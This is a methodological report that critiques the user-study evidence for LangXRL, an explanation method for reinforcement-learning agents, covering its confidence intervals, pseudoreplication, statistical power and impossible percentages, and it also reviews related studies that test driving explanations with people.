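Groups 3 to 6 form the 2 × 2 design. Comparing group 6 with group 1 shows whether LangXRL's sentences help at all, and comparing it with group 2 shows whether the information in them helps. Group 7 shows what highlights and editing add. Researchers who can't recruit enough people for seven groups should keep groups 1, 2 and 7. These would still show whether the complete tool is better than watching replays or reading placebos.

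Everyone would then play 20 battles alongside the same two agents, with the explanations switched off. The instructions would state the time limit, whether an idle marine shoots back, and that only wins count. Participants would earn a fixed bonus for each win, so they would be paid for the same thing they are scored on. They would also see the result of each battle and learn from it, so the researchers should report the first ten battles separately from the last ten. Participants would then play ten more battles with unfamiliar agents, to test whether they had learned about their teammates or about the game. Finally, they would answer questions about what the original agents would do in new scenes.

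For the person-alone score, an eighth group would get the same practice and replays as group 1, then command all three marines in a slowed-down game. The researchers would also need to run the agents at that speed, in case it changes how often the agents win.

The researchers should choose their main comparison before they collect any data. Group 7 against group 1 is the best candidate, because it tests whether someone about to work with these agents should spend ten minutes with LangXRL or just watch the agents play. Comparing group 3 with group 1 would help explain the original result. If group 3 won fewer battles than group 1, some of LangXRL's 13.7-point advantage probably came from the rival method making people play worse.

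## How many people and how much certainty

A StarCraft II player who wins half her battles in the long run will win at least seven out of ten about one time in six, so luck can produce a gain in a short test even with a good comparison group. Wu and colleagues reported win rates of 65.2% after LangXRL and 51.5% after the rationalization method, but they gave no confidence intervals or statistical tests for these rates or for the driving scores. The statistics below for their acting test were calculated for this report from the published rates.

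### Intervals and p-values

A 95% confidence interval is a range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. To calculate one for StarCraft II, suppose that each of the 14 people played 10 battles after each method, for a total of 140 per method, and that the battles were independent of one another. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two win rates would typically vary if researchers repeated the study, is then

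√(0.652 × 0.348/140 + 0.515 × 0.485/140) ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gain of 13.7 points, so it runs from 2.3 to 25.1. At the lower end, LangXRL would bring one extra win in about 43 battles. At the upper end, it would bring one in four.

The 95% describes the procedure used to calculate the interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers repeatedly calculate valid 95% intervals, on average 95% of them will contain the true effect. This doesn't mean that the true gain has a 95% chance of lying between 2.3 and 25.1 points.

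A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero and every other assumption in the calculation were correct. For the StarCraft II gain it is about 0.02, below the usual cut-off of 0.05 for calling a result statistically significant. This 0.02 is not the probability that LangXRL makes no difference. Such misreadings are common even among people with advanced statistical training, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies.

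Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value may be small because some assumption other than the hypothesis being tested is false. In the StarCraft II calculation, the doubtful assumption is that the battles were independent.

### Fourteen people and 140 battles

The same 14 people played all the battles. One had a lot of experience with this kind of fighting, and another had not known the game before the study. If the experienced player wins her first nine battles, she will probably win the tenth, so the tenth adds little evidence about how other people would do.

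*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the mistake of counting repeated measurements as if they came from separate individuals. In its example, a researcher takes ten measurements from each of two rats, drawn from a population whose average is 50. Treating all 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true average. Using one average per rat gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4, which is so wide that it is nearly useless, but it correctly reflects a sample of two rats.

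Counting repeated measurements as independent also produces false positives. Lazic reports that with two groups of ten measurements and a correlation of 0.30 within each group, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 37%. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* discusses experiments in which each mouse receives both treatments several times, a design closer to that of the LangXRL study. In that design, counting every measurement as independent can cause too many false positives if the researchers want to draw conclusions about mice in general.

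The usual correction is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives for students taught in groups:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For the StarCraft II test, m is the number of battles per person and ρ is the within-person correlation. The correlation is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person always gets the same result. With 10 battles per person and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample is 140 / 3.7, or about 38 battles, and the interval becomes √3.7, or about 1.9, times as wide.

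| Assumed correlation | Effective number of episodes per method | Interval for the StarCraft II gain (13.7 points) | Interval for the driving gain (21.9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 2.3 to 25.1 | 12.8 to 31.0 |
| 0.1 | 74 | −2.1 to 29.5 | 9.3 to 34.5 |
| 0.3 | 38 | −8.3 to 35.7 | 4.3 to 39.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | −13.1 to 40.5 | 0.5 to 43.3 |

The true correlation is unknown because Wu and colleagues published no individual scores. Other researchers in the same situation have tried several assumed values. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation*, a survey of 536 people in 12 sections, found effective sample sizes from about 373 down to 100, depending on the value assumed, and cautioned that this calculation shows only how clustering could have affected the results.

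For wins and losses, the correlation equals the variance of people's true win rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average win rate. The StarCraft II interval reaches zero at a correlation of about 0.05, which means true win rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. That much spread is plausible in a small sample that includes both a beginner and an experienced player. The driving interval doesn't reach zero until the correlation is about 0.53, so the driving result is much more robust.

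### Using each person as her own comparison

The intervals in the table may be too wide because they don't account for each person using both methods. Subtracting a player's score with one method from their score with the other largely cancels out the player's skill. If the correlation is 0.3 and comes entirely from skill that affects both scores equally, the StarCraft II interval shrinks to about 4 to 23 points. If half of the correlation carries over from one method to the other, the interval is about −3 to 31 points.

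Differences in how much people benefit do not cancel out. If LangXRL helps beginners a great deal and experienced players not at all, the average gain depends heavily on which 14 people took part. With both scores for each person, researchers could calculate the interval for the average gain without guessing how strongly the scores correlate.

Two other uncertainties weaken the evidence for LangXRL. If participants split their 10 battles between the methods, leaving 70 for each, the StarCraft II interval would run from −2.5 to 29.9 even if every battle were independent. The multiplier of 1.96 is also slightly too small for 14 pairs, for which the usual value is 2.16.

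### The smallest gain a study can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) describes 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive as the usual targets. Researchers often use standardized effect sizes so they can compare tasks with different kinds of scores. For paired scores, the standardized effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

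A two-sided paired test with 14 people has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. With seven people, the effect must be about 1.3 standard deviations for the same power. The smaller sample matters because the abstract reports the gains as gains for end users, and the study had only seven of them.

For the battles, suppose that everyone had the same chance of winning after a given method. The difference between each person's two scores would then vary by luck alone, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. A study with 14 people could reliably detect a gain of about 18 points, and a study with seven could reliably detect a gain of 28. A true gain of 13.7 points would be an effect size of 0.63, which a study with 14 people would detect only about 58% of the time. For driving, the standard deviation would be about 17 points. A true gain of 21.9 points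 would then be an effect size of about 1.3, which a study with 14 people would almost always detect.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. Under the same assumptions, the measured StarCraft II gain has to be at least 12.6 points to be significant in a paired test with 14 people. If the true gain were 5 points, any study of this size that found a significant gain would overestimate it by a factor of at least 2.5.

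A between-participant study needs more people than a within-participant one because differences in skill don't cancel out. The cooking-game study by Fernandes and Sardinha had two groups of 14 and one of 10. Comparing the two larger groups gives 80% power only for effects of at least about 1.1 standard deviations, or about 1.2 when comparing a group of 14 with the group of 10. By convention, 0.8 counts as large, so explanations could have improved performance a good deal without producing a significant result. Fernandes and Sardinha expected large effects and aimed for 30 people, based on similar studies and practical limits. They describe their work as exploratory.

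Suppose a StarCraft II test compares two groups, and each person plays 20 battles. Detecting a true gain of 13.7 points with 80% power would take about 67 people per group if the correlation between the same person's results is 0.3, or 29 if it is 0.1. Detecting half that gain would take about four times as many people. Testing people's skill beforehand could reduce these numbers.

Recruiting more people usually helps more than asking the same people to play longer. If the results of battles played by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, 14 people playing 100 battles each give about as much information as 46 independent battles, while 28 people playing 10 each give about as much as 76. Extra battles are more useful when each person plays both with and without explanations, because they reduce the effect of luck on the difference between that person's two sets of results. However, extra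 battles can't show how much people outside the sample would benefit.

### Analysing wins and losses

A suitable analysis uses the result of every battle and keeps track of who played it. A mixed-effects logistic model does this by giving each person her own level of skill and her own benefit from the explanations. One version for the StarCraft II test is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + bL + cS + u + vL,

where p is a person's chance of winning a battle. L is 1 after LangXRL and 0 after rationalization, and S is 1 for the method she used second and 0 for the one she used first. The number b is the average benefit of LangXRL and c is the effect of practice. Her own skill is u, and v is how much more or less than average LangXRL helps her. The model is "mixed" because it combines effects shared by everyone with effects that vary from person to person.

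The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Using odds keeps every predicted win rate between 0% and 100%, so a player who already wins 95% of her battles can't be predicted to gain another 10 points. At the published rates, the odds of success were 1.8 times as high after LangXRL in StarCraft II and 4.3 times as high in driving.

Fourteen people provide very little information about how much the benefit varies. Calculating one difference per person and running a paired test on the 14 differences is simpler than fitting a model that includes the individual, and it makes the sample size obvious. Lazic lists both approaches as remedies for repeated measurements.

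Recent studies that used such models to test other AI explanations planned for much larger samples. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) calculated that one of its mixed-effects logistic analyses needed 286 participants. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) aimed for 318 people across six conditions and analysed how accurately 316 people understood explanations. Both compared several conditions, so a study of two methods could use fewer people.

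### Testing many outcomes

Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on about 15 outcomes: three measures of fault-finding in each of the two tasks, seven ratings and two acting scores. If the methods were equally good and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. A simple remedy is to divide the 0.05 cut-off by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.003.

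Whether a result is significant can depend on which outcomes researchers count. At a correlation of 0.3 and without pairing, the driving gain has a p-value of about 0.015. This is significant if researchers correct for the two acting scores, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, but not if they correct for all 15 outcomes. Naming the main outcome before collecting data prevents researchers from choosing which outcomes to count after seeing the results.

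Greenland and colleagues warn that choosing which analyses to present by their p-values can produce small p-values where there is no effect. The LangXRL paper shows little sign of such selection, since it reports that LangXRL was rated worse for ease of understanding. Almost every other outcome favoured LangXRL, which would be surprising if luck were the only cause. But the outcomes are not 15 separate pieces of evidence, because they come from the same 14 people, and a participant who enjoyed the interface might have rated it highly on everything and tried harder at the controls.

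### Checking percentages against whole numbers

A simple check can reveal scores that do not fit the expected number of episodes, like the four from the acting test. In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) observed that an average of whole numbers can take only certain values for a given sample size. The same is true of percentages, so a player with ten battles can win 50% or 60% of them but not 55%.

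The StarCraft II score of 51.5% is impossible with 140 battles, because 72 wins would be 51.4% and 73 would be 52.1%. The other scores don't match any whole number of wins out of 140 either.

| Published score | Nearest possible scores with 140 episodes | Example of a smaller total that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 90.3% of drives | 90.0% (126) and 90.7% (127) | 121 out of 134 |
| 68.4% of drives | 67.9% (95) and 68.6% (96) | 93 out of 136 |
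| 65.2% of battles | 65.0% (91) and 65.7% (92) | 90 out of 138 |
| 51.5% of battles | 51.4% (72) and 52.1% (73) | 70 out of 136 |

A fifteenth participant, whom the numbering of the quotations might suggest, wouldn't solve the problem, because none of the scores fits 150 episodes.

Wu and colleagues could have obtained these scores by leaving out between two and six episodes for each, perhaps because the simulator crashed (see the table's last column). The match doesn't show that they did so, since many other percentages would also fit some total between 130 and 140. They may also have averaged each person's success rate after people had played different numbers of episodes, and such an average need not equal a whole number of successes divided by the total. A copying or rounding mistake is also possible.

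Brown and Heathers found many innocent errors when they applied the check to psychology articles. Of the 71 articles they could test, 36 contained at least one impossible value. They asked for the data behind the 21 articles with more serious problems, and nine authors provided data or enough information to check them. All nine articles had reporting errors. The causes included missing answers, excluded participants who were still counted, wrongly reported sample sizes and a spreadsheet formula that selected the wrong cells. Brown and Heathers say an impossible value need not cause alarm, but several in one article give readers reason to wonder what else is wrong.

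The discrepancies in the LangXRL scores are tiny compared with the width of the intervals. They matter mainly because they leave the number of episodes uncertain, and every interval depends on that number. Publishing each person's successes and attempts would settle the number of episodes and also show the within-person correlation.

### How other studies choose their samples

Most researchers who test AI explanations on people don't explain how they chose the number of participants. Peters and Carman examined 220 papers published between 2012 and July 2022. In 88.2% of them, they found neither a statistical justification for the sample size nor a practical one, such as a limited budget. Among the 126 purely quantitative papers, 88.1% reported no power analysis, a calculation of how many participants are needed to detect an effect of a given size.

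Peters and Carman classified 150 of the 220 papers as making claims about people or users in general, and 127 of those 150 did not justify their sample size. Papers that did justify it tended to have larger samples. That doesn't prove that justifying a sample size leads researchers to recruit more people, since well-funded teams may be more likely to do both.

Fourteen participants is a small sample for this field, but not extraordinary. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies with between 3 and 680 participants. The average was 95, but 81 of the studies had fewer than 100. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites Caine's figures for user studies at leading venues such as CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. The median sample in those studies was 20, and the 75th percentile was 46.

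Some later studies of RL explanations have been larger. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* had 100 participants. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none, to test whether explanations help people identify the causes of an agent's failures. Both studies were online, and recruiting online is easier than finding people who already work with RL agents.

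Many papers about explanations don't test them on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and searched their titles and abstracts for signs of human evaluation. This left 253 papers, of which 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested their methods on people. Thirteen of the 128 didn't report how many people took part.

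The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search matched "user" or "human" close to words such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview", but not the phrase "user study", which Wu and colleagues use in their abstract to describe their own work. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had evaluated a method with users. For RL, Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers, or 23%. On any of these counts, most researchers who propose a way of explaining AI publish no evidence that it helps anyone.

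### What small studies can do

A small sample is often enough to find faults in an interface. If a problem affects one user in four, there is an 87% chance that at least one of seven participants will run into it, and a 98% chance with 14 participants. Wu and colleagues learned this way that people struggled to use LangXRL's editing function, and they could try to improve it without a precise estimate of how many users would struggle.

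Peters and Carman accept small samples for early usability work and note that they are quicker and cheaper. A researcher who talks to a few people at length may also learn why an explanation confused them, which the researcher can't learn from a success rate. A drawback of larger samples is that, with enough participants, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

Small samples may also be unavoidable when an explanation is for experts. Suh and colleagues found several evaluations with only two or three specialists, and acknowledge that specialists are hard to recruit, especially ones who haven't helped to build the system. Replacing them with students would make the sample larger but might not show whether the explanation helps experts. Seven RL developers were a sensible group to ask about finding faults in agents. For the driving test, Wu and colleagues could have added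 many ordinary drivers, since a self-driving car would have to serve them too.

Researchers with few participants can still report how large an effect their study could detect. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, and reports that this gave 80% power for correlations of at least 0.5 between automatic measures and people's judgements. It argues that a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use. Wu and colleagues could have made a similar calculation before they began, and decided whether a gain of less than 18 points in StarCraft II would be worth detecting.

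## Other tests of driving decisions

In other driving studies, participants corrected crashes on a screen, drove laps of a racetrack or took over from an automated car. The results support explanations less than Wu and colleagues' driving test did. People who had learned how a car could have avoided past crashes were no better at correcting new ones. Instruction from an AI coach brought some racetrack drivers closer to the ideal route but didn't make them faster than people who had watched the coach in silence.

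### Correcting crashes on a screen

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) presents an algorithm that searches for a small change to an agent's last few actions that would have prevented a failure. For example, a car might speed up twice and then hold its speed for three steps until it hits the vehicle in front. ACTER might find that slowing down at the fourth step would have avoided the crash.

ACTER suggests only action sequences that avoid the crash when the simulator replays the same traffic. Among these, it searches for sequences that stay close to what the agent did, change few actions, change recent actions rather than old ones, and still avoid the crash if the other vehicles behave differently. These aims can conflict, since changing two actions may be safer than changing one. ACTER therefore uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate sequences and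 keeps a set of good compromises.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on an RL agent in a highway simulator. At each step, the agent could move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. ACTER looked back five steps and found a correction for 89% of 247 crashes. When the other vehicles' behaviour varied, the corrections prevented a crash 85% of the time on average.

The user study had 60 online participants, who first saw ten crashes with explanations. One group was shown which action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other was shown only which action to change. Both groups then saw new crashes without explanations and tried to identify which action to change and how to prevent the crash. Gajcin and Dusparic prepared ten test questions but dropped one because of a display error. They had chosen crashes that only one alternative sequence of actions would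 have prevented.

| | Saw the action and the alternative | Saw only the action |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

These percentages fit two groups of 30, each giving 270 answers. People who had seen alternatives identified the right action 115 times, compared with 114 for the others. This similarity isn't surprising, because the examples had given both groups that information. Only the corrections test the value of seeing alternatives, and the group that had seen them corrected the failure slightly less often, 46 times compared with 50.

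A small benefit is still possible. If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of seeing alternatives would run from −7.9 to 5.0 percentage points for corrections. The real interval is probably wider because each person answered nine questions.

The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether participants learned anything from the ten examples. Chance is only a rough substitute for that group. If participants chose among all five steps, guessing would identify the right action 20% of the time. Both groups did about twice as well, but the examples may not be the reason, since many adults can already tell when a car should have braked earlier.

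Chance is harder to work out for the corrections because it depends on whether participants knew the step. If they had to guess both the step and one of the four other actions, they would succeed 5% of the time. If they knew the step and only had to choose a different action, guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and both groups did worse than that. Gajcin and Dusparic don't report a chance level for either question.

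Participants who had seen alternatives rated the explanations as more useful (p = 0.035), more detailed (p = 0.009) and more actionable (p = 0.047). They also reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent (p = 0.034). The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of satisfaction, completeness, reliability or trustworthiness.

These p-values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the direction the researchers expected. Ordinary two-tailed tests would roughly double them, leaving only the rating for detail below 0.05. None of the eight results passes a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the cut-off to 0.05/8, or 0.00625. The rating for detail is the least interesting of the eight, since the explanations with alternatives did contain more detail.

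Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task was too complex for non-experts, who had to connect a chain of states and actions with a crash. Earlier studies of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different outcome, mostly showed people one state at a time. Gajcin and Dusparic also worry that these explanations make people falsely confident, as an earlier study outside RL found.

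The evidence for false confidence is weak, partly because of the p-value. Another reason is that participants rated their confidence in understanding the agent's behaviour, but the test measured whether they could correct its crashes. Asking people how sure they were of each answer, as Towers and colleagues did with Ms. Pac-Man, would have shown whether they were confident when they were wrong.

Another possible reason for the result is that a correction for one crash is little help in preventing another. Slowing down at the fourth step works for one arrangement of cars, but the next crash may call for a lane change. Participants had to work out a general rule from ten examples, and ACTER does not give reasons for its corrections, such as that the car ahead was slower.

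### Learning to drive a racetrack

Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, had people drive both before and after receiving explanations. The 41 participants had at least five years of ordinary driving experience but were new to racing. They drove a simulated Thunderhill Raceway in California, using a full-motion simulator with a real car cabin.

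Each participant drove a practice lap and then a lap as fast as possible without leaving the track or losing control. Participants then watched an AI coach drive four laps in a car controlled by an RL agent. The coach drove its second and third laps more slowly and gave about eight minutes of instruction. The control group watched the same laps without instruction. Finally, all participants drove another practice lap and another fast one.

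Kaufman and colleagues based the instructions on what four expert drivers said while teaching or driving at Thunderhill, on the real track or in the simulator. The instructions did not come from the agent's policy. Some described where to drive, such as "Move the car to the left edge of the track." Others gave a reason, for example that moving left would widen the arc of the next turn and preserve momentum.

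The main score was the average distance from the racing line, the path around a track that lets a driver take the corners fastest. The researchers used the RL agent to calculate this line. The table compares each group's change with the control group's. Cognitive load is the mental effort participants reported after watching the coach.

| Instruction | People | Distance from the racing line | Other driving measures | Cognitive load |
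|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 10 | Got worse | | 13.1 |
| Spoken positions | 10 | 0.3 metres better than control | Smaller gains in top speed and acceleration | 14.0 |
| Spoken positions and spoken reasons | 11 | Improved, but not significantly more than control | No significant difference | 14.2 |
| Line projected on the track and spoken reasons | 10 | 0.3 metres better than control | No significant difference | 11.9 |

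People who heard only positions got closer to the racing line but did worse at driving fast, which was their goal. Their top speed rose by 9.0 miles per hour less than the control group's, and their lap times improved by 10.3 seconds less, though the lap-time difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Kaufman and colleagues think these participants concentrated on their position because they had heard nothing about speed. A slower car is also easier to keep on a chosen line, so some of their improvement in position may have come from driving more cautiously.

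The projected line with spoken reasons has the best results, because that group got closer to the line without a significant loss of speed. But the evidence is thin, since the effect on distance has a t value of 2.0 with 35 degrees of freedom, right at the usual threshold of significance. The effect of spoken positions is a little clearer, with a t value of 2.3, but neither effect remains significant after correcting for the comparison of three groups with the control. Kaufman and colleagues also removed extreme distances from this analysis when a car had gone far off the track, which makes the averages more stable but leaves out some of the worst driving.

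Kaufman and colleagues attribute the weaker result for spoken positions and spoken reasons to information overload. In interviews, participants in that group called the amount of information "overwhelming", while people who saw the projected line did not complain of this. The explanation is plausible, since someone who hears "left edge" has to work out where that is on the road, while a green line shows the place directly. But the differences in cognitive load were not significant. The reported distance comparisons are also between each group and the control, so they don't show that the projected line worked better than spoken positions when both came with reasons.

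Across all four groups, fast laps were 13.8 seconds quicker after watching the coach than before, and top speeds were 5.7 miles per hour higher. Participants had also practised more by then, and the study had no group that only practised. Kaufman and colleagues believe the gains were much larger than practice would produce, but they acknowledge that the study can't separate the effect of practice from that of watching the coach. A group that spent the same time resting or driving extra laps would show how much practice contributes.

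The control group makes it possible to measure what instruction adds to watching, which Wu and colleagues' test could not do. It also shows that the participants' opinions depended little on the instruction. All but three of the 41 participants (93%) agreed that the coach had helped them understand performance driving, so at least seven of the ten people in the control group agreed, although their coach had explained nothing.

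Participants' confidence and self-rated expertise also rose after they watched the coach, with no significant differences between groups. Neither measure predicted who would move closer to the racing line. But the third of participants who trusted the coach most moved closer to the line than the third who trusted it least. This doesn't show that trust helped them learn, because people may have trusted the coach more because they found its driving easy to copy.

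### Explanations judged by a language model

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, which answers questions about a vehicle, such as why it changed lanes. AXIS has a large language model run experiments in a driving simulator. The model can use commands to add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently from a chosen moment, or look up what one was doing. It drafts an explanation after each experiment and stops when it judges that it has enough information, or after ten rounds.

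Suppose a car moves left after another car cuts in front of it. The model removes the other car and reruns the simulation, and the first car stays in its lane. The model then puts the other car back and forces the first car to stay in its lane, which makes the drive slower and less safe. From these two results, the model can infer that the car changed lanes because the other car was in its way.

This method avoids the black shapes that LangXRL leaves in an image, because it removes the other car from the whole simulation. It also lets the effects of removing a car build up over time. But AXIS could mislead users if the simulator doesn't reproduce how each vehicle makes decisions. The vehicles in this study chose their movements with search algorithms that plan ahead, so AXIS has not been tested in the same way with policies learned by RL.

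Gyevnár and colleagues used ten driving scenarios and asked up to three questions about each. Five scenarios showed vehicles driving sensibly, two each included a vehicle that behaved irrationally, and three included vehicles hidden from view. Another language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations in place of human participants. It scored them on scales designed for people, compared them with an expert's explanation, and took tests on predicting the vehicle's goal and next action.

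Without an explanation, Claude 3.5 was right about the goal 56% of the time and about the next action 53%. The table shows its accuracy when given explanations from five language models, each with and without AXIS.

| Model writing the explanation | Goal, model alone | Goal, with AXIS | Next action, model alone | Next action, with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
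| Llama 3.3-70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

AXIS improved predictions of the goal for four of the five models, but predictions of the next action for only two. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 22 questions, so GPT-4.1's rise from 59% to 73% would mean three more correct answers. The standard errors are about 10 percentage points. Explanations from four of the five models working alone left Claude 3.5 slightly worse at identifying the goal than it was with no explanation.

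Correctness scores rose for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a 5-point scale. Part of this improvement may come from how Gyevnár and colleagues selected explanations. For AXIS, they used the explanation from the round with the best combined score for preference and correctness, while the model alone produced only one explanation. Choosing the best of several noisy scores raises the average even if the rounds are equally good. If each explanation had an even chance of scoring 3 or 4, a single explanation would average 3.5 and the best of five would average about 3.97. A driver asking AXIS a question couldn't choose the best round this way, because the correctness scores depend on an expert's answer.

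The goal and action questions test prediction and involve no driving, though Gyevnár and colleagues call accuracy on them a measure of actionability. They also give reasons to doubt the judge, Claude 3.5, which often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances that people might find unnecessary. Long explanations with many causes also seemed to confuse it. Gyevnár and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with people.

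AXIS had the most difficulty when a vehicle broke the rules or a cause was out of sight. The language models seemed to treat every driver as sensible, so they never tried making a vehicle act irrationally. In one scenario, a car stops because another car on a priority road has stopped, which suggests that a third vehicle is hidden behind a building. In such scenarios, the models either missed the hidden vehicle or treated too many vehicles as hidden. A person in the car would particularly need an explanation then, because she couldn't see why the car had stopped.

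### Explanations and takeovers

A takeover, in which a person takes control from an automated car, is a natural test of how people act. The person has to make a decision that matters, and researchers can record when she makes it and how she drives afterwards. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, covers how long people need to take over, how long the situation allows them, and how well they drive.

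In the simulator experiment of *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation had faster initial reactions. But awareness made little difference to the total takeover time or to the minimum time to collision, which is the closest the driver came to a crash, measured in seconds and assuming that nobody changed speed or direction. An explanation could therefore improve a driver's knowledge without making her safer, especially if she has little time to use it.

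Some recent experiments vary the information people receive without explaining a policy. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), 41 people took back control in a simulator built around a real car's cockpit, with either a general prompt or one that also described the risk. The aim was to model how drivers behave in the first seconds after a handover. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) examined people's decisions to take over after a vehicle made suggestions about avoiding a collision, overtaking or choosing a route. The vehicle gave alerts but didn't explain its behaviour.

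Other experiments use explanations but don't measure the quality of the takeover. In *Why do I have to drive now?*, 40 people experienced three takeover requests in a simulator, and half of them received an explanation of the reason afterwards. The study measured trust and acceptance. An explanation given after a takeover can't improve that takeover, but it could help with the next one if the same problem recurs.

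In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei (2025) reports that people understood an automated vehicle's decisions better with interactive text explanations than when they only observed the decisions. The comparison with observation is a strength, but participants were in the role of passengers, and the study tested comprehension rather than driving.

Avgousti's (2025) master's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, came closer to measuring action. Thirty-six people took three virtual-reality drives in CARLA, the simulator Wu and colleagues used. Some heard explanations and others read them. Participants could press buttons to alert the car or intervene, and Avgousti counted how often they did. Neither trust nor button use differed significantly between spoken and written explanations.

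A low number of presses is a good result only if the car doesn't need help. Avgousti studied a car designed to drive itself in all conditions, so the concern was that passengers would interfere with safe driving. With a less capable car, people might press rarely because they failed to notice its mistakes.

A test of whether explanations improve takeovers should count both necessary and unnecessary ones. Suppose a car drives through 20 junctions and makes a dangerous mistake at four of them. A person who takes over at every junction prevents all four mistakes but also interferes unnecessarily 16 times. A person who has learned that the car misses bicycles coming from the right might prevent the same four mistakes by taking over at only five junctions, and unlike the first person, she has shown that she knows when to trust the car.

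Such a test would suit RL agents well. Participants could study an agent's behaviour in an exposure phase and then supervise the same agent, which Wu and colleagues' participants did not do.

### Teaching people to drive and explaining an agent

The tasks in these studies require different abilities, so an explanation that helps with one of them may be useless for another.

| Task | What a participant needs | What the agent does during the test | What can obscure the effect of explanations |
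|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a correction on a screen | A sense of which action led to the crash and what would have been safer | Its past crashes provide the questions | Guessing and ordinary knowledge of driving |
| Drive a lap of a racetrack | Control of the car and a good path through the corners | Nothing | Practice, or giving up speed for a better position |
| Drive in traffic | Control of the car and anticipation of other vehicles | Drives the other vehicles | Practice, caution and crashes that other vehicles cause |
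| Take over from an automated car | Recognition of a problem in time to respond | Drives until the person takes over | Alertness, reflexes and warning signals |

Knowing how an agent behaves helps a participant driving alone on a racetrack only if the behaviour is worth copying. The AI coach could help her without explaining its policy, and its instructions would have been just as useful if a human racing driver had controlled the car. ACTER's corrections are also more about driving than about the agent. The algorithm searches for actions that would have avoided the crash, and it would suggest the same ones if a person had made the same mistakes in the same traffic.

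Explaining an agent differs from teaching someone to drive, and the difference matters most when the agent drives badly. Suppose an AI coach always brakes too late at one corner. A faithful explanation describes what makes it brake late. A learner who takes this as advice will also brake late and run off the track, so understanding the explanation makes her lap worse. In a good driving lesson, she would learn to brake earlier than the coach does. But a passenger who has to decide when to take over needs the faithful explanation, because she can learn from it which corner to worry about.

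When the agent drives well, the same explanation can serve both purposes. Kaufman and colleagues used an agent optimised for the track and measured how far people drove from a line calculated with that agent. Copying the agent was therefore the right thing to do, and participants had no reason to learn where its driving might fail.

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) is a dissertation that reprints the coach study. Kaufman treats learning to drive as one goal among several and argues that what a vehicle communicates should depend on the person's goal. Another study in the dissertation examines how errors in a vehicle's explanations affect passengers' comfort, reliance, satisfaction and confidence. A racing learner can ignore a wrong statement about why the coach turned left and still copy the turn, but a passenger may rely on a similar statement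 to decide whether the car has seen a pedestrian.

Wu and colleagues' driving test mixes the two aims, because either general driving advice or knowledge of the other cars' habits could raise a participant's score. On a racetrack, researchers could separate the aims by making the coach brake too late at one corner. Participants would watch the coach with or without explanations, drive a lap themselves, predict where the coach would brake at each corner, and then supervise it, able to take over. If the explanations taught driving, participants' lap times should improve, including their time through that corner. If the explanations helped participants understand the coach, they should predict the late braking and take over before the corner, even if their own laps were no faster.

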